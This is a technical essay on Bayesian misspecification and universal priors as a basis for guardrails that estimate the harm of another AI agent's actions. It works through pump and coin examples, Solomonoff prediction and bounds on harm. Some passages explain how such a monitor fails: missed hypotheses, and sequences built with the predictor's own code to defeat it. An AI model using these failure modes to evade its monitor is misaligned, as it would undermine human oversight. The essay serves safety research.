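# Do universal or natural-language hypothesis spaces solve Bayesian misspecification?

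## Why a missing hypothesis matters to a system that estimates harm

Bayesian inference learns from data by starting with a set of candidate explanations, giving each a probability, and raising or lowering those probabilities as observations come in. Some AI safety researchers want to use it to supervise other AI systems. Before a system acts, a separate program would estimate the probability that the action causes a specified harm, and would block the action if the estimate were too high. The estimate can be wrong because there is too little data, which more data will usually fix. It can also be wrong because the set doesn't include the true explanation, and then more data can raise the probability of a wrong one. One proposed remedy is to enlarge the set to include every computer program, or every theory that a person could state in language, so that it must contain the true explanation.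 How much this helps in practice is less clear, because a program with limited computing time will examine only a small part of such a set.

### A small harm estimator

Consider a program that supervises a pump. An operator wants to raise the pressure, and the program has to allow this or block it. It works with two hypotheses (or theories), meaning accounts of the world that assign probabilities to observations and, where someone asks, to harm. In one the pump's seal is sound; in the other the seal is worn. Each hypothesis has a prior mass, which is its probability before any data. Each also has a likelihood, the probability it gives to the data that actually arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

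P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the set. The left-hand side is the posterior. Suppose the pressure gauge has given two low readings in a row.

| Hypothesis | Prior mass | Chance of a low reading | Likelihood of two low readings | Posterior | Chance of a burst if pressure rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
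| Seal sound | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Seal worn | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Before the readings, the estimated risk of a burst was 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%. Afterwards it is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%. With a threshold of 5%, the program would have allowed the action before the readings but now blocks it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call such a check a guardrail. They also study stricter versions that use the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. All the bounds on harm they prove require the true theory to have positive prior probability.

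### When the truth has no prior mass

That condition is called realizability, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define in *Embedded Agency* as the assumption that the environment generating the observations has nonzero probability in the prior. Under misspecification, no hypothesis with nonzero prior probability is true.

Bengio and colleagues prove a convergence result that relies on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among those the learner considers. If the learner has a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then the posterior on the true theory tends to 1 with probability one. This holds however small the theory's prior mass was, as long as it wasn't zero.

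Now suppose the pump has a hairline crack in its casing, a fault that isn't in the table. A cracked pump gives low readings one time in five, just like a pump with a sound seal, but it bursts half the time when the pressure rises. Suppose four of the next twenty readings are low. Each low reading triples the odds in favour of a worn seal, and each normal one doubles the odds in favour of a sound seal, so the odds end at 2¹⁶ to 3⁴, or about 809 to 1, for "seal sound". The estimated risk falls to roughly 0.1%, while the real risk is 50%. No number of gauge readings would reveal the error, because "seal sound" predicts the correct rate of low readings.

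The general rule behind this uses a measure of mismatch called relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a hypothesis h it is

D(true ‖ h) = Σ P_true(z) · log [ P_true(z) / P_h(z) ]

with the sum running over the possible observations z. It is zero when h gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. When two hypotheses compete, each new observation shifts the logarithm of their odds, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies, in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller one. So with independent data one would expect the posterior to pile up on whatever lies closest to the truth in this sense. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk, in 1966, with the first study of this behaviour. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved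 a version for very large models, on conditions that include enough prior mass near the closest point and a limit on the complexity of the model.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy can badly misestimate harm, even when accidents do appear in the data. Relative entropy weights each kind of observation by how often it occurs, so a rare event counts for little. For example, suppose a process produces a reading at every step that is high or low with equal chance and, independently, an accident one time in a thousand. Hypothesis A gets the reading exactly right but gives accidents a probability of one in a million. Hypothesis B gets accidents exactly right but gives a high reading a probability of 56% instead of 50%. With natural logarithms, A's relative entropy from the truth is about 0.0059 per step and B's is about 0.0073. If those are the only two candidates, the posterior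 concentrates on A, which understates the risk of an accident by a factor of a thousand.

A misspecified model can still give some correct answers. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example from regression (fitting a curve to noisy points), where a Bayesian who wrongly assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution can still recover the right curve. A harm estimator with the wrong noise model may therefore still estimate the average outcome correctly, but its estimate of the probability of an extreme outcome is less reliable because it depends directly on the noise model.

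Even convergence to the closest hypothesis can fail when the hypothesis set is infinite. Bengio and colleagues remark, without a separate proof, that their result adapts to give this convergence when the truth is missing. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier result by Grünwald and Langford on a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional model. In that problem, the posterior keeps most of its mass on bad hypotheses forever, although the one with the most mass keeps changing. Making the set enormous therefore does not guarantee that the posterior will find the closest hypothesis if the truth is still missing.

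Demski and Garrabrant list what may go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong. Predictions of the next observation are more reliable, since a Bayesian mixture never falls behind any of its members by more than a fixed amount. But a harm estimator depends on estimates of hidden variables, such as a crack in a casing, and on answers to causal questions, such as what happens if the pressure rises.

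### The fair coin

The oscillation is easiest to see in an example from the appendix to the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. A learner observes flips of a fair coin but gives zero prior mass to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. It puts half its prior mass on the hypothesis that heads has probability p, for some p above one half, and half on the hypothesis that heads has probability 1 − p. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by p/(1 − p) and each tail divides them by the same factor, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails.

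With p = 3/4 the factor is 3, so four surplus heads give odds of 81 to 1, a posterior of nearly 99% on a false hypothesis. In ten tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of at least four heads or four tails occurs about 34% of the time. After a hundred tosses the typical surplus is about ten, and a surplus of ten gives odds of 59,049 to 1. The posterior never settles, because the surplus is a random walk with no drift and swings ever further in both directions. The posterior on each hypothesis therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely many times. The rule about relative entropy still holds, but only trivially, because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth and held all the probability mass from the start.

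Suppose heads represents an accident, and the program blocks an action when it estimates the risk to be above 30%. The true risk is 50%, so the program should block every time. But after seeing four more tails than heads, it estimates the risk at 26% and allows the action, while after four more heads than tails, it estimates 74%.

An exact tie like this is a special case. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* considers a similar pair of hypotheses, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and notes that if the coin leans at all to one side, the posterior eventually recovers and concentrates on the better of the two. This can take a long time. If the true probability of heads is 0.51, the drift in the surplus only becomes as large as the chance swings after about 2,500 tosses. The learner then becomes certain that the probability is 3/4, when it is actually 0.51.

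### Absent hypotheses and missed ones

The fair coin and the cracked casing were absent hypotheses. Their prior probability was zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, their posterior probability was zero whatever the evidence. A large hypothesis space brings a second kind of omission. A program can compute the posterior exactly for two hypotheses but not for astronomically many, because the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over all of them. It has to use an approximate sampler, which draws hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, and base its estimate on the draws. A missed hypothesis has positive posterior probability, but the sampler doesn't draw it in the computing time available.

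Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a family of samplers that comes up often in this literature. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to build an object, such as a molecule, step by step, so that the chance of ending with a given object is proportional to a score. They treat probability as a flow through the partly built objects. The flow into each must equal the flow out, and the flow leaving a finished object must equal its score. If the score of a hypothesis is its prior mass times its likelihood, the trained network samples from the posterior without computing the sum over all hypotheses. Most of the search happens once, during training, and later draws take little compute.

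The proof that this works assumes that the network has fully minimised its training objective. Real networks often miss modes, the regions where the probability is high. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a loop in which training rarely visits a hard-to-reach mode, learns little from it, and so continues to visit it rarely. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the training loss may not reveal missed modes, because training checks the flow conditions only along the paths the network tries. Their networks give every object some positive probability, but for some objects it is so small that no realistic number of draws would find them. On a genome-design task with 1,024 known optima, their best method, which divides the space among 64 networks, found 39% of the optima, compared with 31% for networks working independently and 20% for the usual way of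 spreading training over many processors.

Those percentages come from a benchmark where the experimenters knew all the optima beforehand, so they could count the ones they had missed. The percentages don't transfer directly to hypotheses about the world, because a real harm estimator would have no complete list of hypotheses to check against.

### The proposal

Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) proposed to avoid a missing hypothesis by using "computer programs (which we know can represent any computable function)" as hypotheses. With no limit on their size or form, he wrote, "we are confident that a correct explanation, at least one conceivable by a human", is in the set. A hypothesis whose description takes L bits would get prior mass proportional to 2 to the power of minus L, so shorter programs would get more. The system would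 reject an action if it found any hypothesis whose joint probability with the harm, given the data and the proposed action, exceeded a threshold. A later version of the design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), still requires that at least one correct model exist, and supports this requirement by appealing to the generality of language and code.

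One view is that including every theory in the hypothesis set solves the problem. Data can overcome a small prior probability, but not a prior of zero. A hypothesis whose description is 20 bits longer than a rival's starts out about a million times less probable, and in the coin example thirteen surplus heads would make up the difference. Once every theory is in the set, the convergence result for independent data applies to whichever one is true, and the remaining task is to approximate the posterior well. Bengio hopes that the safety guarantees will tighten as computing power grows.

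The other answer is that the proposal moves the problem into the search, where the sampler misses the true theory even though it is in the hypothesis space. Bengio anticipated this. He sorted the errors of a trained sampler into missing modes, spurious modes and small inaccuracies in the probabilities, and considered missing modes the really serious danger. A spurious hypothesis makes the system too cautious, but a missing one can leave it confidently wrong about harm, and drawing more samples from the same network will not reveal the error. He suggested using a second, more exploratory sampler, and also having the system read the scientific literature so that it could miss only theories that people had missed too.

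A program that can describe a cracked casing but never samples that description will put the risk at about 0.1%, just as the program with two hypotheses did, and will let the pump's pressure rise. More computing time might lead the first program to the missing description, but it can't help the second, which has no way to describe a crack. The disagreement is over how much time the first program would need and whether anyone could tell that its search had stopped too soon.

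## Theorems on universal priors: what they guarantee for prediction

Bengio's proposal to use computer programs as hypotheses goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who put a prior over all programs. The theorems about this prior are the best formal argument for a universal hypothesis space. They concern how well a learner predicts its next observation and don't account for the computation this requires.

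### A mixture over all programs

Write all observations as one long string of zeros and ones. A hypothesis μ gives every finite string x a probability μ(x), and its forecast that a one comes next is μ(x1)/μ(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a one. Solomonoff's prior adds up all the hypotheses that a computer can run:

ξ(x) = Σ w_i · μ_i(x)

The sum runs over every program i for a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, and w_i is the program's prior mass. With the description-length prior, w_i = 2^(-K), where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest program. Forecasting with ξ is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which each forecast averages the programs' predictions, weighted by the current posterior.

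*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the same prior in terms of the machine. If the machine's program is generated by coin flips, ξ(x) is roughly the chance that its output begins with x. Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program one time in 1,024, so strings with short programs are more probable. According to a theorem in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a philosophical assessment of the approach, the two descriptions define the same family of priors.

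The mixture's probabilities for "zero next" and "one next" can add up to less than one, because some programs eventually stop producing output and the mixture has to include them, since no algorithm can filter them all out. One can rescale the probabilities or interpret the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends.

### Dominance and the bound on loss

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

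ξ(x) ≥ w_i · μ_i(x)

This property is dominance. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) + log₂(1/w_i)

The log loss of μ on x is −log₂ μ(x), which is the sum of its losses on the individual bits. It is large when μ gave x low probability. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is K bits when w = 2^−K.

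Suppose a 100-bit program predicts every bit of a sequence correctly and with certainty. Its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

If the true hypothesis is itself probabilistic, one can compare the mixture's forecasts with the true probabilities. The expected extra loss at each step is the relative entropy between the two. Measured with natural logarithms, this is at least twice the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, takes this route for a related predictor. For a mixture whose forecasts add up to one, the same steps give

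expected Σ (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (K · ln 2) / 2

where the sum runs over all time steps. An error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, which limits how many such errors there can be.

| Length of the true hypothesis (bits) | Prior mass | Summed squared error, at most | Expected number of errors above 0.1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 693 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 35 | 3,466 |
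| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 347 | 34,657 |

The table shows why a tiny prior mass is much better than zero mass, which would give no bound on the errors. As a hypothesis gets longer, its prior mass shrinks exponentially, but the error bound grows only in proportion to its length.

The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. A learner that has already made 3,000 large errors can't tell how many more it will make, because it doesn't know the length of the true hypothesis. A low total loss also doesn't rule out a fatal error, since a single bad forecast may add only a few bits to the loss.

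### When the world is not computable

The loss bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, because the inequality compares the mixture with each program separately on each string, wherever the string came from. Even if a physical process had no computable description, the mixture would lose at most K bits more than any K-bit program.

Sterkenburg accordingly distinguishes two goals for a universal predictor, reliability and optimality. A predictor is reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. It is optimal if it does nearly as well as every computable predictor on every sequence. Optimality assumes only that the rival predictors are computable, which is weaker than assuming that the data come from a computable process.

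If the world is not computable, convergence to the truth is no longer guaranteed. The usual proof uses a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which requires the mixture to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the truth. The mixture meets this requirement when the truth is among its hypotheses. The loss bound alone guarantees little, as the fair-coin learner described earlier shows. Its two hypotheses each had half the prior mass, so its total loss never exceeds that of the better one by more than one bit. Yet in the long run it loses about a fifth of a bit per toss more than someone who knows the coin is fair. Solomonoff's mixture contains the fair coin and would avoid this failure, but it has no such protection if no program describes the truth.

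The world may also be regular in some respects and arbitrary in others. Kusum recounts an example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They chose the odd bits based on the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor, so that it never fully learns to copy. The probability it gives to the correct bit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many even positions.

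This failure is compatible with the loss bound. A program that copies the even bits and treats the odd ones as coin flips loses one bit per pair, and the mixture's total loss can exceed the program's by at most a constant. So if the mixture loses more than that constant on the even bits, it must make up the excess by forecasting the odd bits better than chance. For a harm estimator, that gain wouldn't make up for the worse forecasts of the even bits if the even bits recorded accidents and the odd ones recorded instrument noise. Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to one corrects the failure for computable rules that determine some of the bits exactly. Lattimore and his co-authors left open whether it also does so for rules that give only probabilities.

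A mixture can sometimes predict well outside its own class. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives an example with finite-memory processes, in which the next observation depends only on the last few. A suitable mixture of predictors for these processes also predicts every stationary process (one whose statistics don't change over time), including those with unlimited memory.

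### How badly a mixture can do

There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each of them some positive mass. No prior can do this for an uncountable class, such as the set of all infinite sequences. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) shows that the guarantee can then fail completely. It constructs a class of predictors for which every Bayesian mixture does worse than the best member by a fixed amount per observation, although some predictor outside the class does as well as the best member in the long run.

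His example uses a coin that shows a one a third of the time. For each sequence typical of this coin, the class contains one predictor. It predicts with the coin's probabilities as long as the data follow its sequence, and if they ever depart from it, it predicts a third symbol forever. On its own sequence, each predictor loses about 0.92 bits per observation. The coin's probabilities alone would do equally well on all the sequences, but that predictor isn't in the class. A mixture over the class loses the same 0.92 bits plus about as much again, because its prior is spread over so many sequences. Averaged over the sequences, its loss is at least 1.84 bits per observation, which is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by assigning equal probability to the three symbols.

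Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proves a positive counterpart for the case where the class contains the true process. However large and unstructured the class, some mixture of countably many of its members achieves the lowest worst-case average loss that any predictor could achieve in the long run. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) had already proved a version of this for classes on which some predictor's error vanishes. Based on the two 2016 results, Ryabko recommends that statisticians enlarge the class until it includes the true process, even if some error then remains forever. If necessary, they can do this by allowing the part nobody understands to be an arbitrary sequence.

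This theorem gives Bengio's strategy limited support from a source with no stake in AI safety. It establishes that a good prior exists, but not that this is the description-length prior. It concerns averages over an infinite future, and Ryabko leaves open how fast a mixture can approach the best average. Even the best worst-case loss may be high. If the class allows every sequence, no predictor, including the optimal mixture, can guarantee doing better than random guessing.

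### The choice of reference machine

K in these bounds is the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. Neth considers a learner that has seen ten zeros. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But on some universal machines the second program is shorter, and a learner using such a machine may expect a one next. Neth compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. The emeralds seen so far fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", and which is simpler depends on which words the language treats as basic.

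Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. That length is fixed, but it can be large. With a 500-bit translator, a 100-bit hypothesis may need 600 bits, which raises the bound on summed squared error from 35 to 208. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) points out that a sufficiently bad machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. It also proves that an average over all universal machines is itself a Solomonoff prior for some machine. Averaging therefore means choosing weights over machines instead of choosing a single machine.

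Defenders reply that the choice of Solomonoff prior stops mattering in the long run. Any two such priors dominate each other, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their forecasts converge with probability one as the data accumulate. Neth accepts this but notes that it gives no reason to predict green over grue after any finite number of emeralds. A harm estimator always relies on a finite number of observations, and it may have hardly any on some questions, such as what an untried action would do.

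Sterkenburg argues that the theorems do not prove that simple theories are more likely to be true. Reliability follows from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive mass, whether or not shorter programs get more of it. The description-length prior does keep the constant small for hypotheses that are short on the chosen machine. But the theorems do not establish whether the truth about a pump or a power grid is among those hypotheses, which is an empirical question.

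### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. The simplest proof adapts an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules. The argument applies to every predictor that a computer can run.

For any such predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. The sequence starts with a zero, and we choose each later bit by running the predictor on the sequence so far. If the predictor gives a one a probability below one half, the next bit is a one; otherwise it is a zero. The predictor is a program, so this procedure is a program too, and the sequence is computable. From the second bit on, the predictor gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least one bit at every step, while the program that generates the sequence has no loss. The predictor's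 extra loss therefore grows without limit, which could not happen if it dominated all programs.

Laplace's rule, for example, gives a one the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits of which k were ones. After the opening zero this is 1/3, so the next bit is a one. It is then 2/4, so the next bit is a zero, and after that 2/5, so a one follows. The procedure produces 010101 forever. Laplace's rule never adapts to the alternation, because it only counts how many ones there have been. A more sophisticated program would predict this pattern, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence that the program predicts badly.

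Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence, so it can't be a program. One can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The approximate forecasts converge to the correct ones, but Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one, and that nobody can tell how far the current one is from the correct forecast. Anyone who wants an actual forecast has to stop somewhere. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

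Neth stresses that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. So a real machine that is supposed to consider all programs still leaves some hypotheses out, however long it runs. This qualifies the idea that a universal hypothesis space always includes the truth and only makes it hard to find.

How much this matters depends on where the data come from. The sequence in Putnam's argument is built to defeat one particular predictor, and there is no reason to expect pumps or weather to behave that way. But an adversary with a copy of the predictor could easily produce such a sequence. The program needs only the predictor's code plus a few lines that output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

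### Two defences that conflict

The two standard objections to Solomonoff's prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that it is not computable. Defenders usually reply to the first that different machines lead to the same forecasts in the long run, and to the second that computable approximations are good enough in practice. Neth argues that nobody can rely on both replies at once.

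The convergence theorem requires that the two priors give probability zero to the same events. Solomonoff priors meet this condition because each dominates the other. Computable approximations need not, because each gives probability zero to some computable sequence and the sequences may differ. For example, one prior might treat every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives probability 1 to an endless sequence of zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of one half, and the second gives it a probability of 1. These two priors are much cruder than any serious approximation, but they show how convergence can fail. Neth also cites Nielsen and Stewart's result that if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which the other gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives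 the two towards complete disagreement.

One could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was meant to avoid ruling out any. One could also say that the learner's real prior is Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting it, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it cannot compute.

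The argument shows that approximations may disagree forever, but not how often well-designed ones would. Neth adds that it poses no new problem for Bayesians who already regard a prior as a set of substantive assumptions. The argument does undermine the claim that a practical harm estimator could be objective because it approximates Solomonoff's prior.

Sterkenburg is more critical and concludes that no universal prediction method exists. Some researchers treat Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard that machine learning gets closer to as computing power grows. He objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable machine and search limit. The advice to approximate the ideal then means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather designers ask what their system must assume and on what kind of data those assumptions fail.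 This is a persuasive criticism of a theory of induction, but for safety even the plain advice to include more hypotheses has some value, as the cracked casing example showed.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

A harm estimator is part of the world it predicts. If the agent it supervises learns which actions get blocked and adjusts its behaviour, a true theory of that agent has to include the estimator. Putnam's argument suggests this is a problem, because a predictor that covers a whole class of programs tends to be more complex than any program in the class, so a world that contains the predictor may fall outside the class.

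Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines a player as having a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The paper illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider it possible that the other plays tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider possible. Two players who reason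 this way therefore each give zero prior probability to the strategy the other is using.

The formal solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether another program, which may also consult the oracle, will output a one on a given input with probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability equals p. Allowing random answers blocks the diagonal argument, in which a program asks whether its own output is more likely to be a one or a zero and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs a one with probability exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

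Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who reason about the class. But a grain of truth doesn't ensure good decisions. A Bayesian player may avoid the actions that would correct its mistaken beliefs when one wrong action can do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues also prove that players converge on near-best responses to one another if each repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts on it, but this policy is unattractive for a system meant to prevent irreversible harm.

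*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes an entire universe, including the agent. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a hypothesis class that includes all computable universes and still gives the agents a grain of truth, so several such agents can predict one another consistently. An agent's own behaviour then becomes evidence about others like it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent can infer that the copy will choose as it does, and cooperate for that reason.

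Kusum, in a research-fellowship report, also studies worlds that are only partly regular, using a predictor that is a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Suppose a computable rule confines the probability of the next bit to a certain range in some situations and leaves it free in others. For example, a rule might put the chance of a burst after two low readings between 10% and 20% and place no limits on anything else. If the rule is true, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one, even when the rest of the world is not computable. The expected sum of the forecasts' squared distances from that range is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / 2, where K is the length of the rule and C is a constant. This result covers rules that give only probabilities, the case that remains open for Solomonoff's own predictor.

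Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. For example, if the predictor keeps giving forecasts between 30% and 40%, the forecast events happen between 30% and 40% of the time in the long run, with forecasts near the edges of the range counting for less. This still allows errors that cancel out, such as forecasting 35% for every action in a mix of safe and dangerous ones.

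No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate one, with answers that converge to the oracle's as it runs. The algorithm can give a preliminary answer at any time, but it can't indicate whether it has run long enough. A predictor that stops the algorithm after a fixed time and forecasts from its current answers is computable, so it fails on some computable sequence.

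## Theorems on harm bounds when the true theory has a tiny prior

The theorems on prediction limit a learner's total loss over a whole sequence, but estimating harm requires a limit on the error about the next action. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write, so that Solomonoff's mixture may lose up to 1,000 bits more than the true theory. If the mixture gives a catastrophe a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the catastrophe happens, the mixture loses 100 bits. Even if the true theory had predicted the catastrophe with certainty, this would be only a tenth of the excess loss the theorem allows, so the mixture could make the same mistake nine more times without violating the theorem.

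Bengio and colleagues therefore prove bounds on the probability of harm from a single action. The bounds hold for any countable list of theories that includes the true one. All programs form such a list, so the bounds apply to a universal prior, where the true theory's prior probability may be extremely small.

### Independent data

Proposition 3.3 covers independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a proposed action, the estimator multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. The proposition guarantees that after some finite number N of observations, the chosen theory's probability of harm is never below the true probability.

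The proof uses the convergence result described earlier, which implies that the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any rival. A rival can then have the larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has posterior 0.6 and puts the risk at 20%, while a rival has posterior 0.3 and puts it at 50%. The products are 0.12 and 0.15, so the estimator picks the rival and overestimates the risk, which is the safer error.

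The rule can fail before N observations. Suppose the true theory has posterior 0.01 and gives a risk of 50%, so the product of the two is 0.005. If a rival has posterior 0.99 and gives a risk of 1%, its product is 0.0099, which is larger, so the estimator reports 1%. The proposition doesn't give a value for N, which can be very large if the true theory has a tiny prior.

The proposition also requires distinct theories, so it doesn't cover theories that agree about everything observed and disagree only about harm, like those of the cracked casing and the sound seal.

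### How far the true theory's posterior can fall

A system that supervises an agent can't realistically assume independent data, since each action changes what happens next. Bengio and colleagues drop this assumption in their other results, along with the requirement that theories be distinct. The true theory's posterior then need not tend to 1, but Proposition 4.2 shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior never falls below δ times the theory's prior.

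The proof tracks the inverse of that posterior, W = 1/P(truth | D). In the pump example, if the seal really is worn, W starts at 10 because "seal worn" had a prior of 0.1. With probability 0.6 the next reading is low, which raises the posterior to 1/4 and lowers W to 4. With probability 0.4 the reading is normal, which lowers the posterior to 1/19 and raises W to 19. The expected value of W after the reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 10, the same as its starting value. However many theories there are, the expected value of W never rises from one observation to the next, which makes W a supermartingale.

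Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from buying. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, buying now and selling at that point would make a profit on average. W therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever climbing from 10 to 1,000, so the posterior of "seal worn" has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.001. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

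No better limit holds in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The true theory assigns a certain result probability δ, and its rival assigns it probability 1. If that result occurs and the true theory's prior is small, its posterior drops to roughly δ times the prior and stays there, because the two theories make identical predictions from then on.

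### Two bounds on harm

Proposition 4.3 turns this limit into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | truth, D) ≤ max over h of [ P(h | D) · P(harm | h, D) ] / ( δ · P(truth) )

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the list of theories may be infinite. The bound follows because the theories on the right-hand side include the true one. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory's posterior is at least δ · P(truth), so its term is at least as large as the true probability of harm.

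This bound can easily exceed 1, and then it provides no information. After two low readings, "seal worn" had a posterior of 0.5 and implied a 20% risk of a burst, so the numerator is their product, 0.1. With δ = 0.01 and a prior mass of 0.1, the denominator is 0.001 and the bound is 100. For a true theory of 300 bits, the denominator is 0.01 × 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹³, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁹¹.

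Proposition 4.5 gives a bound that never exceeds 1. The bound uses a ranking of the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest, and a small number α. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α < δ · P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at all times. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then at least the true harm probability.

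This works well for the pump. With δ = 0.01 and "seal worn" as the truth, α must be below 0.001, so we use 0.0005. After the twenty further readings described earlier, the posterior of "seal worn" is about 0.0012 and the average risk estimate is about 0.1%. That theory is still in the plausible set, so the cautious estimate is 20% and the program blocks the action. If the seal is sound, a few more normal readings will usually remove "seal worn" from the set, and the program will then allow the action.

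### The cost of a tiny prior

With a universal prior, α has to be so small that the plausible set can become very large. An inequality in the paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the set's size to about ln(1/p)/α, where p is the posterior of the leading theory. The table uses δ = 0.01 and p = 1/2.

| Length of the true theory (bits) | α must be below | Theories the set may hold, at most about | Longest exception that stays in the set (bits) |
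|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁴ | 16 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁷ | 26 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 9 × 10³¹ | 106 |
| 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁹³ | 1.4 × 10⁹² | 306 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 7 × 10³⁰² | 1,006 |

Even when the leading theory has a posterior of 99%, the set for a 300-bit truth may contain 2 × 10⁹⁰ theories, far too many to list.

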